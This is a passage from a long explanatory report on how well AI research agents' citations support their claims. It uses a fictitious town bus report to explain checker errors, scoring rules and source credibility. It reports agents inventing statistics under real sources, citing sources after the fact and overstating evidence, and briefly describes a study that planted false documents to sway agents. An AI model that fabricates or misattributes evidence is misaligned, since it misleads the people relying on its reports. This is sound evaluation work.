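The sources support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations help, so precision is 67%.

Published scores often follow other rules. Thakur and colleagues give full support one point and partial support half a point, and to save money they judge only the first citation in each sentence. In the table above, the first citations earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 points, a total of 2.5. Dividing by the four citations gives a precision of 62.5%, and dividing by the five claims gives a recall of 50%. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) judge every citation separately and report the share that gives full support. Only two of the six do, which is 33%. The same five claims therefore score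 from 33% to 67% depending on the rules, so a figure for "citation accuracy" means little until its publisher explains how it was calculated.

### From entailment models to language-model judges

Many earlier checkers used entailment models, which read a source and a claim and predict whether the source implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Thakur and colleagues also list earlier automatic judges that were either general language models following written instructions or language models trained specifically for the task.

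Entailment models cost little to run and are consistent, but they are typically trained on short texts and return a label without a reason. A language-model judge can process a longer document, apply a written definition of partial support and supply a quotation. But its verdict depends on the wording of the instructions and can change when the same question is repeated.

### How checkers err

Some errors arise before the text reaches the judge. If the checker cuts off a long document after a fixed number of pages, and the figures for new passengers are in an appendix, the judge will correctly find no support in the text it received, and the checker will wrongly flag the claim.

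Tables cause similar trouble. A row that reads "Eastmere, 21" is useless without the column heading, because 21 could be the percentage rise in ridership or the number of bus routes. Masimov and colleagues tested a checker on heart-disease guidelines, whose tables grade the strength of each recommendation. When they kept each table whole, 45% of the checker's flags were right. Splitting the tables into single recommendations helped the checker find more errors but also produced more false alarms. The best result, 51%, came from splitting the tables and searching only the relevant section of the right guideline.

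A claim that needs several sources fails the check if the judge sees only one source at a time. In the table above, each source for the Eastmere and Northwick claim gives only partial support, but together they cover it. Showing the judge all the sources at once may not work better, because Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time. A reasonable compromise is to judge each source separately, then judge them together if none is sufficient.

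Qualifiers are easy to overlook when the rest of the claim matches the source. *ReportBench* describes a report in which OpenAI's agent credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." The cited paper describes the method, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. Rasheed and colleagues mention a chemistry agent that attributed reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, where writers often put qualifiers, and judged the sentence fully supported based on its beginning.

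Judges can also find support too often or too rarely. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The humans chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, and GPT-4o chose it for 18%. One reason for the gap is that GPT-4o chose "partial support" when a passage merely shared a theme with the sentence. The two agreed exactly on 56% of the pairs.

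The human assessors also made mistakes. Some missed statements in the middle of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew. Another person reviewed a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. In a separate part of the study, assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but some of the increase probably came from people deferring to the model. Someone reviewing flagged claims should therefore read the claim and the source before looking at the verdict.

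### Whether small judges are good enough

Checking every claim in every report is affordable only if a cheap model can do it. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues compared eight models directly. They generated one long document on 25 topics, from beekeeping to quantum computing, and altered about 60% of its claims by changing dates, reversing causes, exaggerating figures and swapping in citations to irrelevant pages. The models then judged 624 pairs of claims and citations on whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six models had drafted the correct answers, and a person reviewed all of them and settled the disagreements.

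The sources supported only 18% of the claims, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 82% of the time. Leung and colleagues therefore report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the supported claims and is usually right when it accepts one. The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on support, and their margins of error all overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.75, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.71 at less than a twentieth of the cost per verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored slightly higher than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The differences were clearer on relevance, where GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.91.

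Small judges therefore seem good enough for a first pass, but the study tested them on a single, deliberately corrupted document with only about 115 supported claims, too few to separate similar judges. Because all eight judged the same pairs, comparing them directly on those pairs might reveal differences even where their margins of error overlap. The top scorer on each question had also helped draft the correct answers. On the claims where the six drafting models disagreed and a person decided, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but another small model, GPT-5.4-mini, overtook Opus on support.

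For someone choosing a judge, whether it tends to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones matters more than its size. The judges in this study rejected nearly all crudely altered claims and about 86% of those with the subtlest alterations, such as a wrong attribution. Their main fault was rejecting supported claims. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. If the bus report has 120 supported claims, those rates would produce about 22 and 56 false alarms.

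Thakur and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they tested a different model, GPT-4o, with different instructions and ordinary answers instead of sabotaged ones. It isn't safe to assume that a checker is strict or lenient without testing it on similar material.

### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose 40 of the bus report's 160 cited claims lack support. The checker catches 85% of those 40 and wrongly flags 15% of the other 120.

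| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Supported | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

The checker flags 52 claims, of which 34 (65%) are actually unsupported. It also passes 108 claims, of which six are unsupported, so the chance that a passed claim is unsupported is about 6%, down from 25% before the check. The council member has far less to read, but if one of those six is among the ten claims that decide the vote, the checker will not have flagged it.

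A checker's flags are less reliable when fewer of a report's claims lack support. If only eight of the 160 claims lacked support, the checker, at the same error rates, would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 23 supported claims. Fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

The checker's overall score is also misleading. It passes 67.5% of the claims in the first example, while the true share with support is 75%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct this with a formula that dates from 1978. The checker passes 85% of the supported claims and 15% of the unsupported ones, so:

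share passed = 0.15 + 0.70 × true share supported

Solving for the true share gives (0.675 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 0.75. With these error rates, the raw score is too low when more than half of the claims have support and too high when fewer than half do. Two agents can therefore look closer in quality than they are. The correction estimates how many claims are unsupported but cannot identify which ones.

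It also requires measuring the checker's two error rates on claims that people have already judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the estimate to a range of ten percentage points takes about 200 such claims, no matter how many other claims the checker processes. The bus report contains fewer than that, so the error rates have to be measured on earlier reports, and they help only if the checker errs at similar rates on the bus report.

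The human verdicts may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the measured rates then describe how often the checker agrees with the person, not how often it is right. Anyone who knows the person's error rates can adjust for them if the person and the checker err independently, which is doubtful if the same badly written passage misleads both.

### Two audits of flagged claims

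Few studies check how many of a checker's flags were right, but Masimov and colleagues did so for every flag in their cardiology study. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from European guidelines. The researchers ran this test with four ways of searching the guidelines, three times each. The smaller model labelled 606 claim instances as refuted, many of them repeats. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 by hand, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they judged to be real errors.

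Only 284 of the 606 flagged claims, or 47%, contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the checker had flagged them wrongly. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. When each distinct claim is counted once, the share of real errors falls to 59 of 160, or 37%. Treating every flag as an error would have made GPT-5.4 seem about twice as unreliable as it was.

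The checker accepted 14,274 claim instances and wrongly flagged 235, so it rejected roughly 2% of the sound claims. Because few claims were unsound, even this low rate of false alarms produced almost as many wrong flags as right ones, as in the better version of the bus report.

The doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Based on this review, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That is about 450 wrong claims, more than the 284 that the checker caught, though the estimate is rough, with a range from 95 to 963. The errors that the doctor found were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

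A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages exclude errors that no run flagged. Each run cost under two US cents per question. Flags were also more credible when the search methods agreed, as 56% of claims flagged by all four were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged by only one.

GPT-5.4 rechecked the flags using the same five passages as the first model, so the two checks were not really independent. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. Keeping only the flags that both models supported would have raised the share of real errors from 47% to 61%, but lost 50 real errors.

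A flag from this kind of checker is a reason to read the passage and should not trigger an automatic correction. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the refuted claims, and the rewriting introduced about a third of the genuine errors still flagged in the final answers. In some cases the original claim had been correct. An agent told that a correct figure for fare income is wrong may well replace it with an incorrect one.

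The auditor in *AgenticFinBench*, by contrast, flags a claim as "ungrounded" when nothing in the agent's trace supports it. The trace records the agent's calculations and what its searches and other tools returned. The auditor then looks for outside evidence on whether the claim is true. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims proved true.

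Most of the ungrounded claims that were not shown to be true remained unsettled, and few proved false. GPT-6 Astra had the highest proportion of true claims among its ungrounded ones. One of them defined the cost of capital as covering both what lenders charge and what investors expect, which a capable model can produce without looking it up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on software called Pi, had the lowest proportion. About 43% of its ungrounded claims proved true, 40% remained unsettled and 18% proved false. The researchers had only partial traces for some products, so some claims may look ungrounded when they are not.

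The auditor may have been correct in all of these cases, because the agent has no evidence on record for the flagged claims. The sensible response is to look for a source. If the bus report states without evidence that Eastmere has 60,000 inhabitants, the figure is probably right and easy to confirm. The council member should be more wary of an ungrounded figure for how many new passengers used to drive, because a model is much less likely to have learned it reliably in training.

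Grounding doesn't guarantee truth either. One agent reported that inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970, a figure from reading notes on a book that it had retrieved. The book itself gives about 2.5%. *AgenticFinBench* counts the claim as grounded and its content as refuted.

### Testing source use

A citation can pass the support test even if the agent added the source after writing the claim. To test whether the agent used the source, someone has to change what the agent reads and see whether the report changes.

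Wallat and colleagues set out two conditions that a citation must meet if the model really used the cited document. Changing the relevant information in that document should lead the model to change its statement or reach it in some other way. Adding irrelevant documents should leave the citation the same, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested the second condition on Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, appended it to another document and asked the question again. When they used a document that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, the model cited it for the phrase in 57% of cases. With a random document, it did so in 12%.

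*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available. This happened with 9% to 15% of the claims in three Wikipedia-based question sets, and with 3% in a set based on other web pages. The two studies used different models and counted differently, so the 57% is best read as a high figure for one older model.

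The repeat study also shows why such tests need a control. In one version, the researchers added the phrase to a passage that the answer already cited for something else. Without the phrase, new answers cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had picked only passages that the model already cited. With the phrase, the figure was 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without that comparison.

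Even with a control, a model that cites the altered passage could be following instructions, since it was told to cite its passages and this one now contains the added words. The experiment shows that citations can follow matching words, but it does not show where the model got its answer.

Altering the source tests more directly whether the agent used it. A developer could save the pages the agent read for the bus report, change Eastmere's 21% to 31% wherever it appears in the evaluation, and run the agent again on the saved pages. If the new report gives 31%, the agent used the evaluation. If it still gives 21% and cites the evaluation, the figure came from somewhere else, such as a news story or the model's training. Removing the evaluation is simpler but reveals less, since the agent may find the figure on another page and cite that. An agent's results also vary from run to run, so the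 developer needs several runs with the original pages for comparison.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar test that adds a source. The researchers wrote credible-looking documents that supported false conclusions and inserted them into the work of research agents, including Google's. None of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. What agents read can therefore change what they conclude, but using a source doesn't guarantee quality, since an agent may be relying faithfully on a consultancy's sales leaflet.

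In systems with several agents, a change to a page may never reach the agent that writes the report. The systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined give this writer a plan, short research notes and a list of source addresses. If the developer alters the evaluation but reuses old notes, the 21% will stay in the report because the notes contain it, even if the model has not memorized it. The developer therefore has to rerun the system from the point where the agent reads the page.

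This takes much more computation than a support check, which needs only one or two model calls per citation. It is practical for the ten claims the vote depends on, but only for someone who can run the agent on saved pages. The council member, who has only the finished report, cannot do it.

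## How often citations fail and where the errors arise

The flag calculation above assumed that 40 of the bus report's 160 cited claims, or one in four, lack support. Published tests suggest that this rate is realistic and may even be too low. Their results vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Published support rates

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields supplied the other 135. A judge model compared each statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, including sources the statement did not cite. Citation accuracy, one of eight measures, is the share of citations that the judge confirmed. Others include the share of relevant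 statements that no listed source supports, and whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side.

Citation accuracy for the research agents ranged from about 40% to 80%. OpenAI's agent scored highest, at 79%, and Perplexity's scored 58%. In the Perplexity agent's answers, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Its average answer had six citations and about 30 statements, of which only about seven were relevant to the question. Most of its accurate citations must therefore have supported irrelevant statements.

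Some of these results look doubtful. OpenAI's agent scores exactly 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, an unlikely coincidence over 303 questions. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40% in the text and 50% in the table.

Onweller and colleagues, in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 newer models as research agents and fetched the pages they cited. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant to the claim. However, the share of pages that supported the claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the claim is sound. The paper reports using 130 questions, but every model's rate of producing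 a cited report matches a whole number out of 30, so the results probably come from 30 questions.

Agents scored higher in older tests. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected reports on 100 expert-written tasks in April and May 2025. Citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's agent, 81% for Gemini's, 84% for Grok's and 90% for Perplexity's. *ReportBench*, from August 2025, found that 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent and 73% of those from Gemini's matched their sources.

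| Agent | Du and colleagues | *ReportBench* | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini | 81% | 73% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 90% | Not tested | 58% |

The tests agree closely on OpenAI's agent but differ by more than 30 percentage points on the other two. Most of that gap probably comes from the tests themselves. The companies may have changed their products between tests, but two agents are unlikely to have become that much worse in four months.

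Comparable support rates for the models of late 2026 are hard to find. Wu and colleagues published results in November 2026 that include GPT-6 in ChatGPT's research mode, but their judge verifies only claims that could affect its assessment of a report, so it produces a quality score rather than a failure rate.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested recent models for a related fault, drawing conclusions stronger than the evidence. They extracted each report's main conclusions, then used one model to collect supporting passages from the cited documents and another to collect passages that qualify or contradict the conclusions. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially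 misleading, was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of such verdicts, so the true shares may well be lower. Even so, the problem seems to persist in newer models.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from the questions. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a version of DeepResearch Bench with stricter demands for facts and citations. Most systems had lower citation accuracy on it than on the original.

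The failure rate depends even more on whether a study counts whole answers or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study of seven models in which 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the same study found that about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A long report will nearly always fail if one bad claim is enough to fail the whole report. If each of the bus report's 160 cited claims had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 80%.

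Uncited claims can change a score just as much. When Hirsch and colleagues ran Nvidia's AI-Q on 50 questions, its citation precision was 88%, but its citation recall, which falls when claims lack citations, was only 65%. Du and colleagues leave uncited claims out of citation accuracy, but they give a report with no citations a zero. *ResearcherBench* publishes separate scores for whether sources support the cited claims and for how much of the report has citations. A claim without a citation can still be true. In *ReportBench*, web-connected models checked the uncited statements from OpenAI's agent and judged 96% of them correct.

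Judges also differ in strictness. Onweller and colleagues made two choices that lower the score. Their judge fails a claim if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. Their program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the writer never meant it to cover.

A strict judge may also reject supported claims, as the judges that Leung and colleagues tested often did. Suppose a judge rejects 30% of supported claims and accepts 5% of unsupported ones. A measured support rate of 48% would then correspond to a true rate of about 66%. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge, but they don't report the error rates needed for this correction. Du and colleagues report that, on 100 pairs of statements and links, their judge agreed with 96% of human "support" verdicts and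 92% of human "not support" verdicts. In the DeepTRACE audit, the correlation between judge and human verdicts was only moderate, at 0.62.

Finally, judges cannot read every page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not access about 15% of pages and excluded them. The problem is worse for scientific topics. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven research agents and found that 37% of the real papers they cited were closed or behind a paywall, so a judge may see only the abstracts.

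A reader can reasonably expect between a fifth and a half of the bus report's 160 cited claims (32 to 80) to fail a careful check. The lower end applies to a leading agent answering a question with plenty of public evidence. Many of the failures will be partial, such as a correct figure with the wrong year.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also tested how the amount of research affects how often the cited pages support the claims. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches.

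| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers attribute the fall in support to information overload. On this view, a model that has collected more passages still picks pages on the right topic but attributes some facts to the wrong page.

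The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage, and some of the numbers appear to be small. GPT-5.4's 78.6% with two calls is consistent with 11 citations out of 14, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 92%. Much of Claude's 22-point decline could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large for chance to explain much of it, unless a few bad reports account for most of the decline. GPT-5.4 also scored 48% in the main test, where the leading models made at least 73 calls, but only 36% to 37% with a limit of 70 or 100. Something other than search depth evidently changes the score by ten points or more.

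Even if the decline is real, overload is only one possible cause. Another is that the claims get harder as agents make more calls. An agent with two calls can do little more than repeat what a page states, such as the year Eastmere abolished fares, while an agent with 150 can compare ridership across six towns. A judge that checks each citation separately would reject sound comparisons. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) criticizes DeepResearch Bench for this.

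Agents also tend to search more when a task is hard, which can make searching look harmful. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources to write a reference for a popular paper and about 65 for an obscure or recent one. Onweller and colleagues avoid this problem by setting limits on the number of calls, but the claims can still differ from one limit to another because the agent decides what to write from the material it finds.

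Truncated pages could produce the same pattern. A longer search may turn up more long documents, with the important figures deep inside. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is usually enough to identify the topic. If the support judge also received only part of the page, support would fall while relevance stayed high, as in the experiment. The paper mentions no such limit for the support judge, so this explanation is conjecture.

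The agent may also have lost the text before it began to write, because its system may have cut or summarized the earliest pages after 150 calls to save space. If so, the error arose in storage, and the remedy would be to keep the original passages rather than search less.

Other studies do not clearly show that searching does harm. *LifeSearch* (2026) compares 12 systems on practical research tasks and finds that those taking more steps scored higher overall, with a rank correlation of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37%. But a better model may both search more and write better. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems citing more documents overstated their conclusions more, but the relationship nearly disappeared when they compared reports from the same system.

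Settling this would require an experiment that keeps the evidence and the claims the same and changes only the amount of surrounding material. An experimenter could give a model the Eastmere evaluation, ask it to write up ten points that the evaluation covers, and then repeat the task with 20 and with 140 other pages about bus fares added. A judge who had the whole evaluation but didn't know which version they were reading would check the results. If fewer claims were supported as pages were added, overload would be the likely cause. If the number stayed the same, harder claims, lost text or faulty judging would be better explanations. An easier first step would be for a person to recheck the rejected claims from the 150-call reports against the full pages.

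*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests how well models answer questions when they receive the evidence alone and when the same evidence is inside a long text. In controlled synthetic tasks, models often answered correctly in the first case but used the evidence much less effectively in the second. Long texts can therefore overload models, but the effect depended on the task and the system, and the experiment did not involve agents writing cited reports.

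Until someone runs the deciding test, the council member has no good reason to ask for a shallower search, because it could easily miss the most important evaluation. But "150 sources consulted" is not a reason to trust the citations.

### How much of each source the writer sees

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested whether an agent reads enough of the sources it cites, using a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a real scientific paper. It saw the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of every source. In half of the runs it received papers found by a search, and in the other half it received the papers cited in the original paper.

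When the text shown to the writing model increased from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58% with papers from the search, and from 37% to 58% with the original authors' papers. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. A second, independent judge model also found a clear improvement in both cases. The writing model made more cited claims when it saw more text, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

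When the model relied on its own search, it cited only about 40% of the papers that the original authors had used, and giving it longer excerpts did not help. In a separate test of shorter briefs, deleting or rewriting weak claims afterwards improved how well the sources supported the claims, but the model then cited even fewer of the papers that the original authors had used.

The experiment used one small model and one random seed, and even 1,500 characters is less than a page of text. The excerpts also always started at the beginning of the paper, so the gain may have come from reading past the abstract rather than from reading more text. Testing excerpts from random places in each paper would separate these two explanations.

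Larger models also often read very little of their sources. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. In the bus report, such a snippet could easily include Eastmere's 21% rise in ridership but omit the new routes that caused half of it.

The researchers then had both models write their reports again, this time with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially stronger than the evidence.

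| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The full documents added about 324,000 tokens of text for a typical Sonnet 5 report, yet the conclusions became more accurate. This counts against the simple overload theory that any extra text does harm. It is compatible with a narrower version, in which models have trouble with many pages they don't need but can handle long documents they do need.

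### Which component makes the errors

A developer who wants to reduce errors has to know which of an agent's components is making them. To find out, Hirsch and colleagues built a method that compares what each component wrote with what it had received, instead of comparing only the final report with the original pages.

A judge model first looks for passages in the component's input that support a given sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence contains fabricated material. If they do, the judge sets aside any passages without citations and checks whether the rest are still sufficient. If they aren't, the component has relied on uncited material. Finally, the judge checks whether the sentence carries the citations attached to its supporting passages. An accurate sentence can therefore still count as an error because its citation is missing or incomplete.

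The method traces an error in a final report backward, starting with the component that wrote the report. If that component handled the sentence correctly, the method checks the component that produced the supporting passages, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page.

To check the method against human judgment, two people independently classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the first two was substantial (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The method's verdict matched the human verdict for 76% of the sentences. That is good enough to find a system's weak points, but about a quarter of the individual verdicts may be wrong.

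They then applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single documents had errors. The error rate was 62% for the search component's summaries of several documents and 70.8% for the notes that the researcher component wrote from them. In MS-Agent, the error rate for summaries of single pages was 0.9%. Merging sources therefore looks much riskier than condensing one. However, AI-Q's researcher component also runs on a smaller model than its coordinating component, and the study did not test the same model in both roles.

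Although the notes were poor, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the coordinating component, which assembles the report, and only 14.8% arose at the researcher component. Many errors in the notes never reach the report because the coordinator doesn't use everything it receives. The method also works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the coordinator drops a citation from a sentence that the researcher component had already got wrong, the method attributes the error to the coordinator. The 84.7% is therefore best read as the share of errors for which a developer working backward from the report would find the first mistake at the coordinator.

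About 30% of the coordinator's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation problems, such as a missing source. The third system, TrajectoryKit, uses a small model throughout and had a more serious fault. Its coordinator often made up a precise statistic and attached a real source that did not contain it. Only 7% of the claims that needed a citation had support, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 59% for AI-Q. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a separate measure of report quality, so a well-written report can evidently have very little valid support.

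Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to test two fixes on AI-Q separately. One gave the coordinator the original snippets instead of the researcher component's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each fix raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The snippets raised citation precision from 88% to 94%, and the instruction raised it to 91%. Report quality hardly changed.

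The standard errors on the recall scores are three to four percentage points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. Comparing the results question by question would give a clearer answer, since every version answered the same 50 questions. The fixes are easy enough to be worth trying anyway. After the added instruction, the researcher component's share of the remaining errors rose from 15% to 23%, so its notes are a sensible target for the next fix.

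## Judging whether the agent chose good sources

A support check does not test whether the cited page is accurate. It would therefore pass the bus report's figure of $300,000 a year for collecting fares, even if the source is the leaflet by a consultancy that sells free-bus schemes. If collecting fares actually costs $150,000 a year, free buses will cost the town $150,000 a year more than the report claims.

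An agent that reports its sources accurately has not necessarily chosen credible ones. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 98,020 claims in Google's AI summaries and found that 11% lacked support in the cited pages. They describe the credibility of the sources as largely independent of how accurately the summaries reproduced them. A high support score is therefore weak evidence that the sources are credible. Some published scores also combine the two measures. Wu and colleagues, for instance, grade source quality and support together under the heading "Evidence".

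### Tracing a claim to its origin

Investigating all 60 of the bus report's sources would take far too long, but the council member can investigate the ones behind the ten claims the vote depends on.

The first step is to find out who published the page and when. The data may be older than the page; an article from this year may repeat a passenger count from 2019. The next step is to look for the primary document, meaning the survey, accounts or dataset in which the figure first appeared. If the page doesn't link to it, searching for the figure together with a distinctive phrase will often turn up earlier versions. The original page hardly matters once the reader has the primary document.

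Then they should ask what the publisher could know. A bus operator knows how many people boarded because its machines count them, but it needs a survey to learn how those people would otherwise have travelled. The publisher's interests matter too, though an interest does not make a figure false. The town's own accounts are the best source for fare income even if the council wants to keep fares. Interests distort figures most where the publisher could choose what to count, as the consultancy could when it decided which staff and machines belong to "fare collection". A statement against the publisher's interest, such as an operator's admission that most of its new passengers used to walk, deserves extra weight.

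Finally, the council member should count how many independent origins a claim has, which may be far fewer than the number of links.

### Six citations and one press release

Suppose the bus report says that 40% of the new passengers in Millbrook, another fictitious town with free buses, used to drive. It cites six pages.

| Cited page | Where the page got the figure |
|---|---|
| Local newspaper | The bus operator's press release, reprinted almost word for word |
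| National news site | The local newspaper |
| Transport trade magazine | The press release |
| Environmental group's blog | The national news site |
| Online list of free-bus schemes | The trade magazine |
| AI-written page of "free bus facts" | No source given, but the wording matches the online list |

All six pages exist and contain the figure, but they all trace back to one press release, which the operator issued three weeks before its contract came up for renewal. The survey behind it asked 212 new passengers whether they had ever made the same trip by car, and 85 said yes. So someone who drove once in the snow and cycled for the rest of the year counts as a driver. The survey supports the much weaker claim that 40% of those asked had made the trip by car at least once.

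Counting copies as independent reports can make a reader much too confident. Suppose the council member thinks the 40% figure is as likely to be true as false, and that a source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75%. Six independent reports would each multiply the odds by three, giving 729 to 1, or 99.9%, but six copies of one report leave the probability at 75%.

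Sources are often only partly independent of each other. A newspaper that asked a transport operator for its data and checked the sum adds some evidence to the operator's own claim. Two evaluations that analyse the same passenger counts give two opinions based on one measurement. Shared quotations, identical rounding and, above all, identical mistakes suggest that pages have a common origin.

### What rating schemes measure

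Librarians often teach students to rate a source on its currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The list is a useful reminder, but adding up the scores is risky. The consultancy's leaflet is recent, relevant and identifies who wrote it, so it could earn a decent total despite its purpose. Readers can't judge its accuracy from the leaflet alone. A serious conflict of interest should prompt a search for another source, however well the original scores on everything else.

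Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, automated a longer scheme. A language model gave each page eight scores from 1 to 5. Three covered the content (relevance, accuracy and neutrality) and five covered the page (freshness, owner, author, the site's reputation and layout). They applied the scheme to 3,996 sources from 12 systems, including chatbots, AI search tools and Google Search. GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89 out of 100, and ten of the other systems scored between 78 and 82.

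The small differences among those ten mean little. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages by hand. The model's worked examples came from the same set, so its errors on unfamiliar pages may be larger than reported. Even on those 45 pages, its freshness scores were off by an average of 0.91 points. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

Such scores can also count the same quality several times. Jin and colleagues found that the scores for owner, author and reputation tended to rise and fall together, so a well-known institution benefits three times. It may benefit again from the accuracy score, which is highest for pages that cite government, academic or scientific sources. Such citations are a sign of accuracy, but the consultancy could cite a ministry on every page of its leaflet and still inflate its own estimate.

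Authority also depends on the question. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A scheme that always ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly rank *Pravda* above Oppenheimer. A transport ministry is a good source on national bus use, but regular passengers may know better whether Eastmere's buses are now too full to board.

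Lists that score whole websites also omit many good sites, especially small ones. Xu and colleagues used a list that rates 11,520 web domains from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.0 and Facebook at about 0.41. It had scores for only 60% of the links that Google's summaries cited. The National Football League's official site had no score, though it is the primary source for the league's announcements. Eastmere's council website would probably be missing as well.

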